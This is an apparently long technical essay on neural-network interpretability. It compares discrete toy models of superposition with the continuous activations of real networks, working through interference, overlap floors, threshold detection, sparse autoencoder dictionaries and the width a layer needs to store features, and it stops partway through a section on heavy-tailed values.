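# Discrete toy models and the continuous activations of real neural networks

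## What the toy models assume and what real activations add

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, called the layer's activations, or activation vector, for that input. The length of this output list is the layer's width. In a language model, the activations at a middle layer carry the information that later layers use to predict the next word. Training, not an engineer, determines how they encode this information, and the individual numbers seldom mean much on their own. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, therefore tries to describe activations in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "the text is in French".

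Most of this work rests on an additive picture. Every feature i has a direction wᵢ, which is a vector as long as the layer is wide, and a value fᵢ, which is the number that multiplies the direction on a given input. A feature that is off has value zero. The activation vector h is the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ, or h = Wf for short,

where the matrix W has the directions as its columns. A French contract, on this picture, produces the French vector plus the legal vector plus whatever else applies to it.

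To use a feature, a later layer has to get its value back out of the sum. A rule for doing so is a readout, and the simplest one multiplies h by the feature's own direction:

wᵢ·h = |wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ.

The first term is the signal. The second is interference, which other active features add because their directions overlap with wᵢ. There would be no interference if the directions were all perpendicular, but a layer of width m can fit only m perpendicular directions, so some must overlap if it stores more than m features. Storing features this way is called superposition.

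Two facts limit the interference from superposition. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width, so the overlaps can be small. And if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, only a few terms in the interference sum are nonzero. Superposition is also the leading explanation of why many single neurons respond to unrelated things, but *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that perpendicular directions not aligned with the neurons would have the same effect.

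### Two families of toy model

The standard small model comes from the AI company Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained an autoencoder, a network whose task is to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. The input x is a list of n invented feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1 with every number equally likely. The network compresses the list to h = Wx, which has only m < n entries, and rebuilds it as

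x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and b is an adjustable offset for each feature. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. Because the experimenters invented the features, they can compare what the network represents with the true features, which nobody can do directly for a language model.

Without the ReLU, such a network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU and sparse inputs, it stores extra features in overlapping directions. If only feature i is active, every other feature j receives wⱼ·wᵢ times the value of i. If that number is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero and the overlap causes no error. If it is slightly positive, a negative offset b can push it below zero first, but the offset also shrinks the values of active features. The essay on polysemanticity objects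 that the model is still penalized for any positive interference, whereas a real network would presumably learn to round small amounts away. Its evidence is that interpretability tools that do this rounding outperform tools that don't. This is suggestive, but it is direct evidence only about the tools, not the networks.

The other family of toy models computes logical statements. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, and Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how few neurons a network needs to compute many statements of the form "A and B" at once. Every feature is Boolean, with a value of exactly 0 or 1, and sparsity is a hard cap on the number of active features rather than a probability. Hänni and colleagues also require a linear readout to be within a small error ε of the true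 value on every allowed input, whereas the 2022 autoencoder has a ReLU in its readout and only has to do well on average. Adler and Shavit argue that the Boolean abstraction makes proofs possible while keeping the problem of managing interference. Hänni and colleagues name the restriction to Boolean features as the first limitation of their framework, since continuous features may well be common in real networks.

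Of the two families often called "discrete", only the Boolean models are fully so. In the 2022 autoencoder, the off state is discrete, but an active feature can take any value between 0 and 1. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) write each value as a product, x = u·v, where u is randomly 0 or 1 and determines whether the feature is on, and v is its strength. The Boolean models are the special case in which v always equals 1. Variation in strength matters even in toy models. Guo and colleagues derive that in wide layers the leading part of the reconstruction error is proportional to the variance of v, so that part would vanish if every active feature had the same known strength.

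### The idealisations, taken apart

"Discrete versus continuous" therefore hides several separate assumptions, and a result may depend on one of them and not on the others.

| Idealisation | 2022 autoencoder | Boolean circuit models |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero when off | Yes | Yes |
| One fixed value when on | No: anything from 0 to 1 | Yes: always 1 |
| No noise added to h | Yes | Yes, apart from interference |
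| Similar frequencies, light tails | Yes, in most experiments | No frequencies, only a cap on how many are on; no tails |
| Independent features | Yes, in most experiments | Not needed where a result covers every input under the cap |
| One direction per feature | Yes | Yes |

The evidence on how far real activations depart from each of these assumptions is uneven. Much of it comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), tools that rewrite activations as sparse sums of learned directions. Each learned unit, or latent, is an estimate of a feature and may be a poor one.

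*Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) describes two extremes. In one, every dimension always carries an informative nonzero number; in the other, all the information lies in which units are on. The higher layers of the study's small language model were closer to the on/off extreme than the lower ones. But the model's neurons use ReLUs, which output exactly zero for any negative input, so the finding is evidence about neurons more than about features.

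Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested the fixed-value assumption more directly in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* by forcing every latent to be either 0 or 1. This made the reconstruction of real activations worse, so the strengths carry information that on/off values lose. The binary latents seemed easier to interpret at first, but they included more uninterpretable units that fire extremely often, and after an adjustment for frequency the continuous latents were slightly more interpretable. These results don't establish whether the network uses the strengths.

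The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a noise term ξ to the additive model, giving h = Wf + ξ. Any linear readout then splits into signal, interference and a residual. The residual ξ need not be random, because it also includes structure that the chosen list of features leaves out, and nobody has a complete list for a trained network.

The assumption of similar frequencies looks plainly false. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranks SAE latents by how often they fire and finds an approximate power law in the middle of the range, with exponents between −1.00 and −1.20, so the hundredth latent fires roughly a tenth as often as the tenth. Frequency drops even faster among the rarest latents. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs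 designed for such a distribution beat SAEs designed for equal frequencies by more than 10% on a measure of how well they preserve the language model's performance. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) had already used power-law frequencies in its toy models, though its feature values were still uniform between 0 and 1.

Elhage and colleagues draw feature values uniformly between 0 and 1, so a value can never be more than twice the average. They call this choice arbitrary in a footnote and add that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be very natural. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. A feature at twenty times its usual strength would send twenty times the usual interference into every readout it overlaps with, and an offset b that works for the usual amount would then fail.

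The assumption that features are independent fails in real text, where texts that mention December tend to mention Christmas. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that most work on superposition has nevertheless assumed sparse, uncorrelated features. It also argues that correlation can make interference helpful, because a little December signal leaking into the Christmas readout usually makes that readout more accurate. The 2022 study included experiments with correlated features, but its central account treats interference as harmful.

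The last idealisation is that each feature has a single direction. Some quantities, such as the months of the year, don't seem to fit on one direction, and language models lay the months out in a circle. A Boolean feature can only represent whether something is there, which Prieto and colleagues call presence-coding. They distinguish this from value-coding, which represents a continuous quantity such as an angle.

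### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition shows what several of these assumptions do. We can store two features in a single number by giving them opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and read the first back as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| True f₁, f₂ | Noise | h | Readouts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | Exact |
| 0.9, 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0 | Exact |
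| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | Both missed |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | First too low, second missed |
| 0, 0 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1, 0 | False trace of the first |
| 1, 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0 | First slightly too low |

The scheme works at any strength when one feature is on, but fails when both are on. Two active Boolean features cancel and leave the same h as an empty input, so only h = 0 is ambiguous. With continuous features, values of 0.9 and 0.4 leave h = 0.5, the same as the first feature alone at half strength, and every h strictly between −1 and 1 is ambiguous in this way. The readout attributes h to a single active feature, the simplest explanation, which is usually correct.

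How often is "usually"? Let each feature be on with probability p, independently of the other. The usual score is R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For Boolean features the ReLU readout errs only when both are on, which happens with probability p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p). So, as Shi and colleagues work out,

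R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p),

which is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. As the features get rarer, joint activity gets rarer much faster, and recovery approaches perfection.

A linear readout does not benefit from rarer features in this way. Any linear estimate of f₁ changes whenever h does, and half the variance of h comes from f₂, so the best such estimate explains exactly half the variance of f₁ at every p. As the features become rarer, the estimate's squared error and the variance of f₁ shrink in proportion. The same result holds for continuous values, because the argument requires only that the two features be independent and have equal variance.

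The ReLU result also holds for continuous values. When both features are on, the error in each readout is the smaller of the two values, and the average squared error is 1/6 for values uniform between 0 and 1. The score becomes 1 − 2p/(4 − 3p), or about 0.95 at p = 0.1 and 0.995 at p = 0.01. For rare features, the unexplained share is about half as large as in the Boolean case, so the Boolean model overstates the error here.

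Noise does far more damage. With p = 0.01 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to h, the Boolean score falls from 0.99 to about 0.49, because both features are off on 98% of inputs and the noise then appears in one readout or the other. For uniform values, whose variance is only a third as large, the plain ReLU readout does worse than a constant guess. Making the features rarer lowers the score further, since the signal shrinks while the noise stays the same. For Boolean features, reporting 1 if h exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise brings the score back to 0.99, because noise of this size almost never reaches the threshold. The same threshold applied to uniform values would remove half of all real activity.

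### What it means for a result to carry over

No trained network will match a toy model exactly, but a toy result can "carry over" in three senses. In the strictest sense, the same behaviour appears in the real network, such as a particular arrangement of directions in a language model. In a looser sense, the same scaling law holds. Guo and colleagues find that the error of a sufficiently wide toy layer falls roughly as one over the width, and a real network could follow that law with quite different constants. In the loosest sense, only the qualitative mechanism is the same. For instance, a nonlinear step might suppress interference in both, even if by different amounts.

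In the two-feature example, the behaviour, the scaling law and the mechanism can change separately. Going from Boolean to uniform values changes the behaviour, because two active features no longer vanish together, but the scaling law holds, with the unexplained share still shrinking in proportion to p. Adding a fixed amount of noise breaks the scaling law but leaves the mechanism in place, since the ReLU still deletes interference of the wrong sign.

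Researchers who build toy models have mostly expected their broad findings, rather than the exact details, to carry over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, to generalise, but were much less sure about the geometry and the training dynamics. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), whose theory assumes independent features, predicts that its qualitative conclusions will hold when features occur together, but leaves the size of the effect to future work.

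Such bets are hard to test because the features of a trained network are themselves estimates. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-step scale. Near the bottom, some decoder can recover the feature's value from the activations. Near the top, changing the feature changes the network's behaviour through the predicted route, and the account correctly predicts cases it was not fitted to. The claim that a toy-model mechanism explains how a network computes needs evidence from the upper steps, but a successful readout alone supplies evidence only for the lower ones.

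## Detecting a feature versus measuring its value

A later layer may use a readout to detect whether a feature is on or to measure its value, and interference does much less harm to detection. Suppose a Boolean feature reads 0.87 because other features have added −0.13 to its readout. The true value can only be 0 or 1, so a threshold at 1/2 turns 0.87 into exactly 1 and removes the error. If the feature could take any value between 0 and 1, the same threshold would still show that it is on, but the true value could be 0.8, 0.87 or 1, so the error could not be removed from the measurement using the reading alone.

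Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a condition under which the threshold never fails. Let every feature direction have length 1, and let μ be the largest overlap (dot product, ignoring sign) between any two of them. If k Boolean features are on and noise moves no readout by more than ν, an active feature's readout is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ − ν and an inactive one's is at most kμ + ν. So a threshold at 1/2 labels every feature correctly if kμ + ν is below 1/2, which is half the gap between off and on.

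With continuous features, that gap shrinks to the distance between zero and the smallest value an active feature can take. If an active feature can take any positive value, there is no gap, so even detection requires a minimum active value.

### The floor on overlap

This matters because the overlaps can't be made as small as we like. Suppose there are F features and the width is d, with F larger than d. The dot products between all pairs of directions form a table with F rows and F columns. The diagonal entries are 1, because each is the dot product of a direction with itself, and the other entries are the overlaps.

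Since the directions lie in only d dimensions, this table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is F, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries. When d numbers have a fixed sum F, the sum of their squares is smallest if they all equal F/d, and it is then F²/d. The diagonal accounts for F of this total. The remaining F(F − 1) entries therefore have an average square of at least

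(F²/d − F) / (F(F − 1)) = (F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

Three directions at 120° to each other in a plane reach this lower bound. Each overlap is −1/2, so its square is 1/4, which matches the formula.

The bound is related to one that Lloyd Welch published in 1974. Borobia and colleagues prove it for every linear readout, including those that don't use the feature's own direction, as long as a feature with value 1 adds exactly 1 to its own readout. Without that condition, a readout could make interference tiny by scaling down its whole output, including the signal.

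When F is much larger than d, the floor is close to 1/d, so the typical overlap stays at about 1/√d even as more features are added. Doubling the width d reduces this overlap by only about 30%.

### Counting false detections

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the floor on the mean squared overlap is 9,000/(1,000 × 9,999), or about 0.0009, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.03. If 20 features are active at value 1, the interference in the readout of an inactive feature is the sum of its overlaps with those 20. When the signs of the overlaps are unrelated, their variances add to 20 × 0.0009 = 0.018, so the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.134.

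The floor fixes only the average squared overlap, so estimating the number of errors requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the interference is Gaussian and centred on zero, a threshold of 1/2 is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, and an inactive feature crosses it with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. With 9,980 inactive features, there is about one false detection per input. Misses are far rarer, at about one in every 750 inputs, because only 20 features are active.

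Measurement is much less accurate than detection on the same inputs. Each of the 10,000 readouts is off by about 0.134, so the squared errors add up to 180, while the squares of the true values add up to only 20. Guessing zero for every feature would be more accurate. Scaling the estimates down reduces the error, but if the features are independent and have equal variance, a linear readout still explains on average only d/F of a feature's variance. That fraction is 10% here and was one half in the earlier example of two features in one dimension.

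Now change one thing at a time:

| Change | Standard deviation of the error | Threshold | Chance that an inactive feature crosses it | False detections per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: 20 features at value 1 | 0.134 | 0.5 | 0.01% | about 1 |
| Noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each readout | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.14% | about 14 |
| Lower threshold, to catch weak features | 0.134 | 0.1 | 23% | about 2,300 |
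| One feature at value 10, the other 19 at 1 | 0.327 | 0.5 | 6.3% | about 630 |

The noise raises the standard deviation by only a quarter but multiplies the false detections by fourteen, because the threshold is far out in the tail, where a small increase in spread greatly increases the number of values that exceed it.

Lowering the threshold does the most damage. A feature with value 0.3 crosses a threshold of 0.5 only about 6% of the time, and a threshold of 0.1 about 94% of the time. But the lower threshold also produces more than two thousand false detections, which make the real weak features hard to pick out.

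The last row is the heavy-tailed case. Interference variance depends on squared values, so the one strong feature contributes 100 and the other 19 together contribute 19. A single feature at ten times the usual strength increases the variance more than quadrupling the number of active features does. The strong feature is easy to detect, but it adds error to the readout of every other feature.

*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) tested an approximation similar to the Gaussian assumption on random directions. The tests used up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, with 2 to 24 features on at value 1, and ran 40,000 trials for each combination. As failures became rare, the predicted failure rate approached the measured one. Those trials had no heavy tails. The assumption matters more when tails are heavy, because one overlap then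 dominates the sum. If every overlap were exactly 0.03 or −0.03, the last row would give about 420 false detections instead of 630, which is still the same order of magnitude.

The baseline also assumes slightly too little overlap. When each feature's own direction serves as its readout, random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, or 0.001. Even this small excess over the floor doubles the false detections to about two.

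A threshold above 1/2 works better for Boolean features. Nearly all features are off, so raising the threshold prevents more false detections than it adds misses. At 0.6, the baseline has about 0.04 false detections and 0.02 misses per input, or about one error every sixteen inputs. Borobia and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations with 65,536 random directions in 256 dimensions. A threshold of 0.5 recovered the full set of active features in at least 95% of trials with up to two features on, and raising it to 0.6 extended this to four. With two features on, the typical error of a linear readout was 0.088, which did not impair detection.

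Continuous values leave no such gap between inactive and active features. If the 20 active values are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the 2022 autoencoder, the features are weaker on average. The interference therefore falls to about 0.077, and the threshold can drop to 0.29 with the same one false detection per input. About six of the 20 active features still fall below the threshold, whereas almost none of the Boolean features did.

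### How wide the layer has to be

The same example explains why published estimates of the necessary width differ so much. Some guarantees cover every possible combination of active features, and others cover nearly all of them.

The calculation above let positive and negative overlaps cancel. In the worst case, the 20 active features are those whose directions have the largest positive overlaps with the direction of an inactive feature. For random directions in 1,000 dimensions, each of these overlaps is about 0.1, and together they push the inactive feature's readout to about 2, four times the threshold. Because all the overlaps are positive, the interference grows in proportion to k, the number of active features, rather than to √k. Overlaps shrink only as 1/√d, so the width d has to grow roughly as k² to keep the interference below the threshold.

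Vompa cites a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues on the width a single linear readout needs to read every combination of k active features to within a fixed error. A width of about k² log F is enough, and no choice of directions or readout works with much less, so the required width grows nearly quadratically with k.

If the guarantee may fail on rare occasions, cancellation is allowed to help. Vompa shows that for random directions and values no larger than 1, all readout errors stay below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if, without noise,

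d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2F/δ).

The required width is now linear in k. For 20 active features out of 10,000, an error below 1/2 and a failure rate of 5%, the formula gives about 2,060 dimensions. This bound is conservative, and a somewhat narrower layer would be enough. Any noise uses up part of the permitted error, which leaves less for interference.

The third approach, sparse optimisation, looks for a small set of features that together reproduce the whole activation vector h, instead of reading each feature separately. One standard method chooses, from all the lists of feature values that would produce h, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, this recovers every combination of k active features from a width of about k log(F/k), up to a constant factor.

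It also recovers the values, so superposition doesn't make errors in continuous values inevitable. Reading each value in a single linear step leaves the interference in, but once the 20 active features are known, the 1,000 numbers in h give 1,000 equations for 20 unknowns. Without noise the solution is usually exact, and with noise the remaining error is about as large as the noise.

| Readout | Guarantee | Width for k active features | What the values must satisfy |
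|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every combination | Nearly k² | A maximum value |
| Linear | High probability | k log F | A maximum value |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination | k log(F/k) | Nothing, if there is no noise |

If we add a threshold to a linear readout to detect a feature rather than measure its value, the minimum active value also matters. Borobia and colleagues show that, with the maximum set to 1, worst-case detection depends on the distribution of values only through this minimum. How often the values in between occur makes no difference, because the worst case is equally bad however rarely it happens. The average squared error of a linear readout depends instead on the average squares and products of the feature values, so two distributions that agree on these give the same error, even if one is Boolean and the other continuous.

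Any guarantee that assumes a maximum value is poorly suited to heavy-tailed feature values. In Vompa's calculation, the sum of squared values can replace k. If one feature's value goes from 1 to 10, that sum rises from 20 to 119, and the required width rises in proportion, from about 2,060 to about 12,300 dimensions. That is more than the 10,000 needed to give every feature its own perpendicular direction.

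Yet whether heavy tails are a problem depends on the readout. The same strong feature can help a greedy method, which finds the largest feature, subtracts its contribution from h, and then looks for the next one. Subtracting the feature at value 10 removes nearly all its interference and reduces false detections from about 630 to fewer than one. Vompa found this pattern in real activations. Feature strengths in language models fall off steeply from the strongest to the weakest, which favours greedy subtraction, while flatter strengths in vision models narrow its advantage.

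Neither guarantee clearly applies to a trained network. The high-probability results are averages over random directions, as Borobia and colleagues point out for their own version, whereas a trained network has one fixed set. If training has given overlapping directions to features that often occur together, the signs won't cancel as they do for random directions. Sparse optimisation requires knowing the directions and usually takes many steps. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can carry out such step-by-step methods, but this isn't evidence that trained transformers actually use them.

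### Do continuous features interfere more?

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues argued in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) that interference is significantly greater for continuous features than for binary ones, because a small value of one feature can look the same as a large value of another that overlaps with it. The last two rows of the false-detection table are examples.

Interference between features can be alternating or simultaneous. In alternating interference, one feature is on and an overlapping one is off, and the readout for the second should stay at zero. A threshold does this well. In simultaneous interference, both features are on, and the readout should give each one's normal strength rather than the sum. This requires capping high values as well as cutting off low ones, which the usual nonlinear functions in a network do poorly.

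The evidence was a comparison of two toy studies. In the 2022 autoencoder, which had continuous features, superposition tended to fit no more than about five features into two dimensions, and those interfered noticeably. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) trained the same kind of network on a limited set of examples. Each input had 10,000 features, each zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, and the network had to compress the input to two dimensions.

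With few training examples, the network memorised them. Its feature directions formed a messy scatter, but the two-dimensional activation vectors of the examples were evenly spaced around a circle. With a large training set, the network stored five of the 10,000 features, with their directions arranged in a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. Independent researchers reproduced both outcomes.

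A memorised example behaves like a Boolean feature, because the input either is that example or isn't. So two dimensions held many Boolean items but only five continuous ones. However, an input can never be two training examples at once, so the memorised examples could not interfere by being active together, as the five features could. Gurnee and colleagues admit that this confounds the comparison. The two cases also differ because Henighan and colleagues rescaled every input to the same length to make memorisation easier. They note that a network with separate weights for storing and reading would not need this.

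A construction in the appendix of Gurnee and colleagues makes it possible to separate the two explanations. Place n feature directions at equal angles around a circle of radius α, and read them out with the 2022 autoencoder's formula, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W now has these directions as its columns. If exactly one feature is on, at value 1, the readout is perfect for any n when

α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² cos(2π/n).

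The offset b exactly cancels the interference in the two neighbouring features and leaves the active feature at 1. However, α² and b become very large in magnitude as more features are placed on the circle. For five features, α² is about 1.4 and b is about −0.4, while for 100 features they are about 507 and −506.

Even when only one feature is on at a time, varying its value is enough to break the dense arrangement. With five features, a true value of 0.9 reads as 0.86, which is a small error. With 100 features, 0.9 reads as 0. A value of 1.1 reads as about 52, and both neighbouring features read as about 51 although they are off.

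Activating two features at once also causes errors. If two neighbouring features out of the 100 are active, each with a value of exactly 1, both read about 507 instead of 1. If the two features are opposite each other, both read 0. This construction therefore allows dense packing only when features have fixed strengths and are never active together. The argument that continuous values interfere more is sound in this case, but comparing five features with many memorised examples doesn't show how much of the difference is due to that interference.

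Word pairs in a language model come close to meeting both requirements. "Social security" is either the current pair of words or it isn't, and no other pair can be current at the same time. In an early layer of a billion-parameter language model, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that respond to "social security" and to many unrelated pairs. No single neuron identifies the phrase, but the sum of their activations separates it almost perfectly from all the other word combinations the researchers observed.

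Other features that are true or false in the world may not have Boolean values inside a network. A text is either in French or not, but a network may have to add up many small clues to tell, and the resulting value then behaves more like a probability. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this makes such features harder to store in superposition, and they found neurons in middle layers that seem to respond to French text and little else. This fits the argument, but they also suggest that a network may dedicate a whole neuron to the language of a text because that feature is so useful. They tested only binary features and categories converted to binary features, and say they are not confident that the results carry over to continuous features.

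### Released dictionaries against random directions

The directions that interpretability tools have estimated for language models can be compared with the floor. Borobia and colleagues measured 40 published matrices from five model families. Only 24 of these are sparse autoencoders, as the paper's abstract and results table show, although its text sometimes describes all 40 that way. The other 16 come from the language model LFM2.5-350M itself, one from each of 16 layers, and each contains the directions along which that layer's neurons write their output.

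For each matrix, they used the best linear readout for its directions and calculated the cross-talk, which is the average squared interference that one feature at value 1 causes in the readout of another. They divided this by the floor, then did the same for an equal number of random directions of the same width.

The random directions were at 1.0000 to 1.0005 times the floor. All 40 released matrices were higher than their random counterparts, at 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the floor, and both the lowest and highest of these values came from sparse autoencoders. Being close to the floor therefore doesn't show that training has produced a clever arrangement, because random directions are also close to it without any training.

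The excess comes from differences in leverage between features. The leverage hᵢ of feature i is the share of its variance that the best linear readout would explain if all features were independent and equally variable. The leverages add up to d, and the least total cross-talk that feature i can receive is 1/hᵢ − 1. If every leverage equals d/F, the average cross-talk is at the floor. If leverages differ, cross-talk rises more for the features with less leverage than it falls for the others, so the average is higher. For example, if half the features have a leverage of 0.05 and half 0.15, the average cross-talk is 37% higher than if all had 0.1.

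In the worked example, an excess of 20% would raise false detections from about one per input to a little over three if it affected all features equally, but in practice a small number of features with low leverage contribute much of the excess.

Borobia and colleagues also calculated, for every matrix, a number of active features at which some feature provably becomes undetectable, meaning that no weighted sum of the activations with a threshold labels it correctly on every allowed input. This number was 13 to 45 for the released matrices, which was 4 to 40 lower than for random directions of the same shape.

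This is a worst case in two ways, since it depends on a single bad feature and on the most unfavourable combinations of active features. These dictionaries are meant for 50 to 64 active features. With that many active, the calculation rules out nearly every feature even for random directions, so we can learn little from it about typical inputs. The paper also overstates its result when it calls the random directions "still safe" at the point where a released matrix fails. The calculation can prove failure but not safety, so random directions may fail earlier than it shows. It assumes Boolean features, and allowing weaker active values could only make failure happen earlier.

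The way sparse autoencoders are trained doesn't by itself produce the excess cross-talk, at least for the one pair of models compared here. The research group EleutherAI had released sparse autoencoders trained on ten layers of the small language model SmolLM2-135M, and others trained in the same way on a copy of the model with random weights. Cross-talk was 1.0105 to 1.1351 times the floor for the trained model and 1.0038 to 1.0065 times the floor for the random copy. It was higher for the trained model in each of the ten layers.

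The excess does not by itself indicate a defect. If each direction in a perpendicular set is used for two different features, the arrangement is exactly at the floor, yet no readout can tell the two features in a pair apart. The measurement also counts latents that never fire, although they cause no interference. And the average gives all features equal weight, whereas a network may do better by giving more room to common or important ones.

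## How many features a layer stores when values and frequencies vary

The calculations so far assumed that every feature has a direction, but a network may leave features out during training. In the 2022 autoencoder, each feature had its own dimension, shared dimensions with other features in superposition, or was not stored at all, depending on how sparse and how important the features were.

Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with five features of unequal importance in a layer of width 2. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was off 80% of the time, the network stored the top four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped only the least important. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers call the switch into superposition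 a phase change, and say it is very unclear what generalises to real networks.

### Two groups of features in a narrow layer

Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on a much larger scale, with n = 10,000 features, of which an average of E = 50 are active per input. All features are equally important and frequent. The value of an active feature is uniform between 0 and 2, so its mean v̄ is 1 and its variance σ² is 1/3.

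In narrow layers, identical features split into two groups. In one group, the features' directions had length around 1, and in the other they had shrunk almost to zero. The offsets b split in the same way. Since the features are interchangeable, only the randomness of training can determine which group a feature ends up in.

The split comes from a trade-off between the error from leaving features out and the interference from storing them. Leaving a feature out adds an error of about (E/n)(v̄² + σ²), its average squared value, however wide the layer is. Storing it exposes it to interference and adds interference to every other stored feature. If the layer stores r features, the total interference error therefore grows roughly as r², while the error avoided by storing them grows only as r. In a narrow layer the best r is below n. Widening the layer weakens the interference, so the best r rises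 until it reaches n.

Training followed this pattern. To count stored features, Guo and colleagues use

r = (Σsᵢ²)² / Σsᵢ⁴,

where sᵢ is the length of feature i's direction. If k directions have equal length and the rest vanish, r is exactly k. The fraction r/n rose continuously to 1, which is why they call the change a continuous transition from partial to full representation. With 50 active features, networks of width 350 and above had reached full representation. At width 350 there are about 29 features per dimension. Narrower layers were in superposition too, since r was always larger than the width m, but they stored only some of the features.

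The critical width grows as

m* ~ E log(n/E),

with a constant factor in front. For E = 50 and n = 10,000 this is about 265. Doubling the number of active features raises it by 74%, while multiplying the total number of features by ten raises it by only 43%. The width that sparse optimisation needs to recover every combination of active features grows in the same way, although the autoencoder uses only a single ReLU step.

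If a language model layer had a million features with 64 active at a time, the formula would give about 620 dimensions, well below the few thousand that large models have. But both numbers are typical of feature-finding tools, and nobody knows the true ones. Guo and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a language model. Below a critical width that scaled as E log(n/E), the models' loss levelled off, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features.

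### Why the spread of values matters

Now suppose the layer is wide enough to store everything. The readout of one feature is then

ReLU(g(v + η) + b),

where v is the feature's true value, the gain g is the squared length of its direction, and η is the interference. On average, E features are active, and each contributes its squared value times a squared overlap of about 1/m, the floor from the previous section. When m is much smaller than n, the variance of the interference is therefore

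τ² = E(v̄² + σ²)/m.

Most features are off on any one input, and their readouts should be zero. A negative offset b = −βτ keeps them at zero when interference is below about β standard deviations. Rarer features mean more inactive readouts to keep at zero, so the best β grows as √(2 log(n/E)), which is 3.3 when one feature in 200 is active.

The same offset also lowers the readout of every active feature by βτ. A gain slightly above one can make up for this on average, but it also amplifies deviations from the average. With an offset of −0.2 and a gain of 1.2, a value of 1 comes out as 1, but 2 comes out as 2.2 and 0.5 as 0.4. For values uniform between 0 and 2, a gain of 1.15 minimizes the mean squared error due to the offset, reducing it from 0.04 to 0.01.

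In general, the best gain leaves an error of

β²τ² · σ²/(v̄² + σ²)

for each active feature. When we insert the formula for τ², the factor v̄² + σ² cancels and β²σ²E/m remains. A feature is active on a fraction E/n of inputs, so the average loss per feature is, to leading order,

L ≈ (2σ²E²/(mn)) · log(n/E).

What remains if σ = 0, so that every active feature has the same strength? The appendix of Guo and colleagues gives a fuller expression, which also includes the interference that gets past the offset and the interference in the active readouts. At σ = 0 the gain fully repairs the damage done by the offset. To leading order, the offset can then be as strict as necessary at no cost, and the loss becomes

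L ≈ v̄²E²/(mn).

This is the interference in the active features' own readouts, which a ReLU passes along with the signal. Features of identical strength therefore still interfere, and their loss falls as 1/m, but without the logarithm. When one feature in 200 is active, minimising the fuller expression numerically gives about 3.7 E²/(mn) for values uniform between 0 and 2, compared with 1 E²/(mn) for values of exactly 1. When every active value is 1, a threshold that rounds readouts to 0 or 1 could also remove most of the remaining interference.

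Guo and colleagues varied the spread σ from 0 to 1/√3 with 16 active features. The loss rose with σ, as predicted, but the critical width fell. The simple formula for the critical width contains a factor σ²/(v̄² + σ²), so it predicts a rise from zero at σ = 0. Their full numerical calculation correctly predicts the fall. The formula probably fails because it assumes weak interference, which does not hold near the transition. With E = 50 and m = 350, τ is about 0.44, so an offset of three standard deviations would exceed the average value of an active feature.

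The Boolean idealisation therefore understates the error of a wide layer and overstates the width at which a layer starts to store every feature.

### When a few large values dominate

The derivation treats the interference as Gaussian, which is slightly pessimistic for uniform values. In a version of the network with all directions forced to the same length, training reduced the average squared overlap to its lower bound, then reduced the loss further by making large positive interference rarer than in a Gaussian distribution.

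The Gaussian assumption is likely to be wrong in the other direction for heavy-tailed values. Guo and colleagues trained only on uniform values, so what follows is inferred from their formulas.

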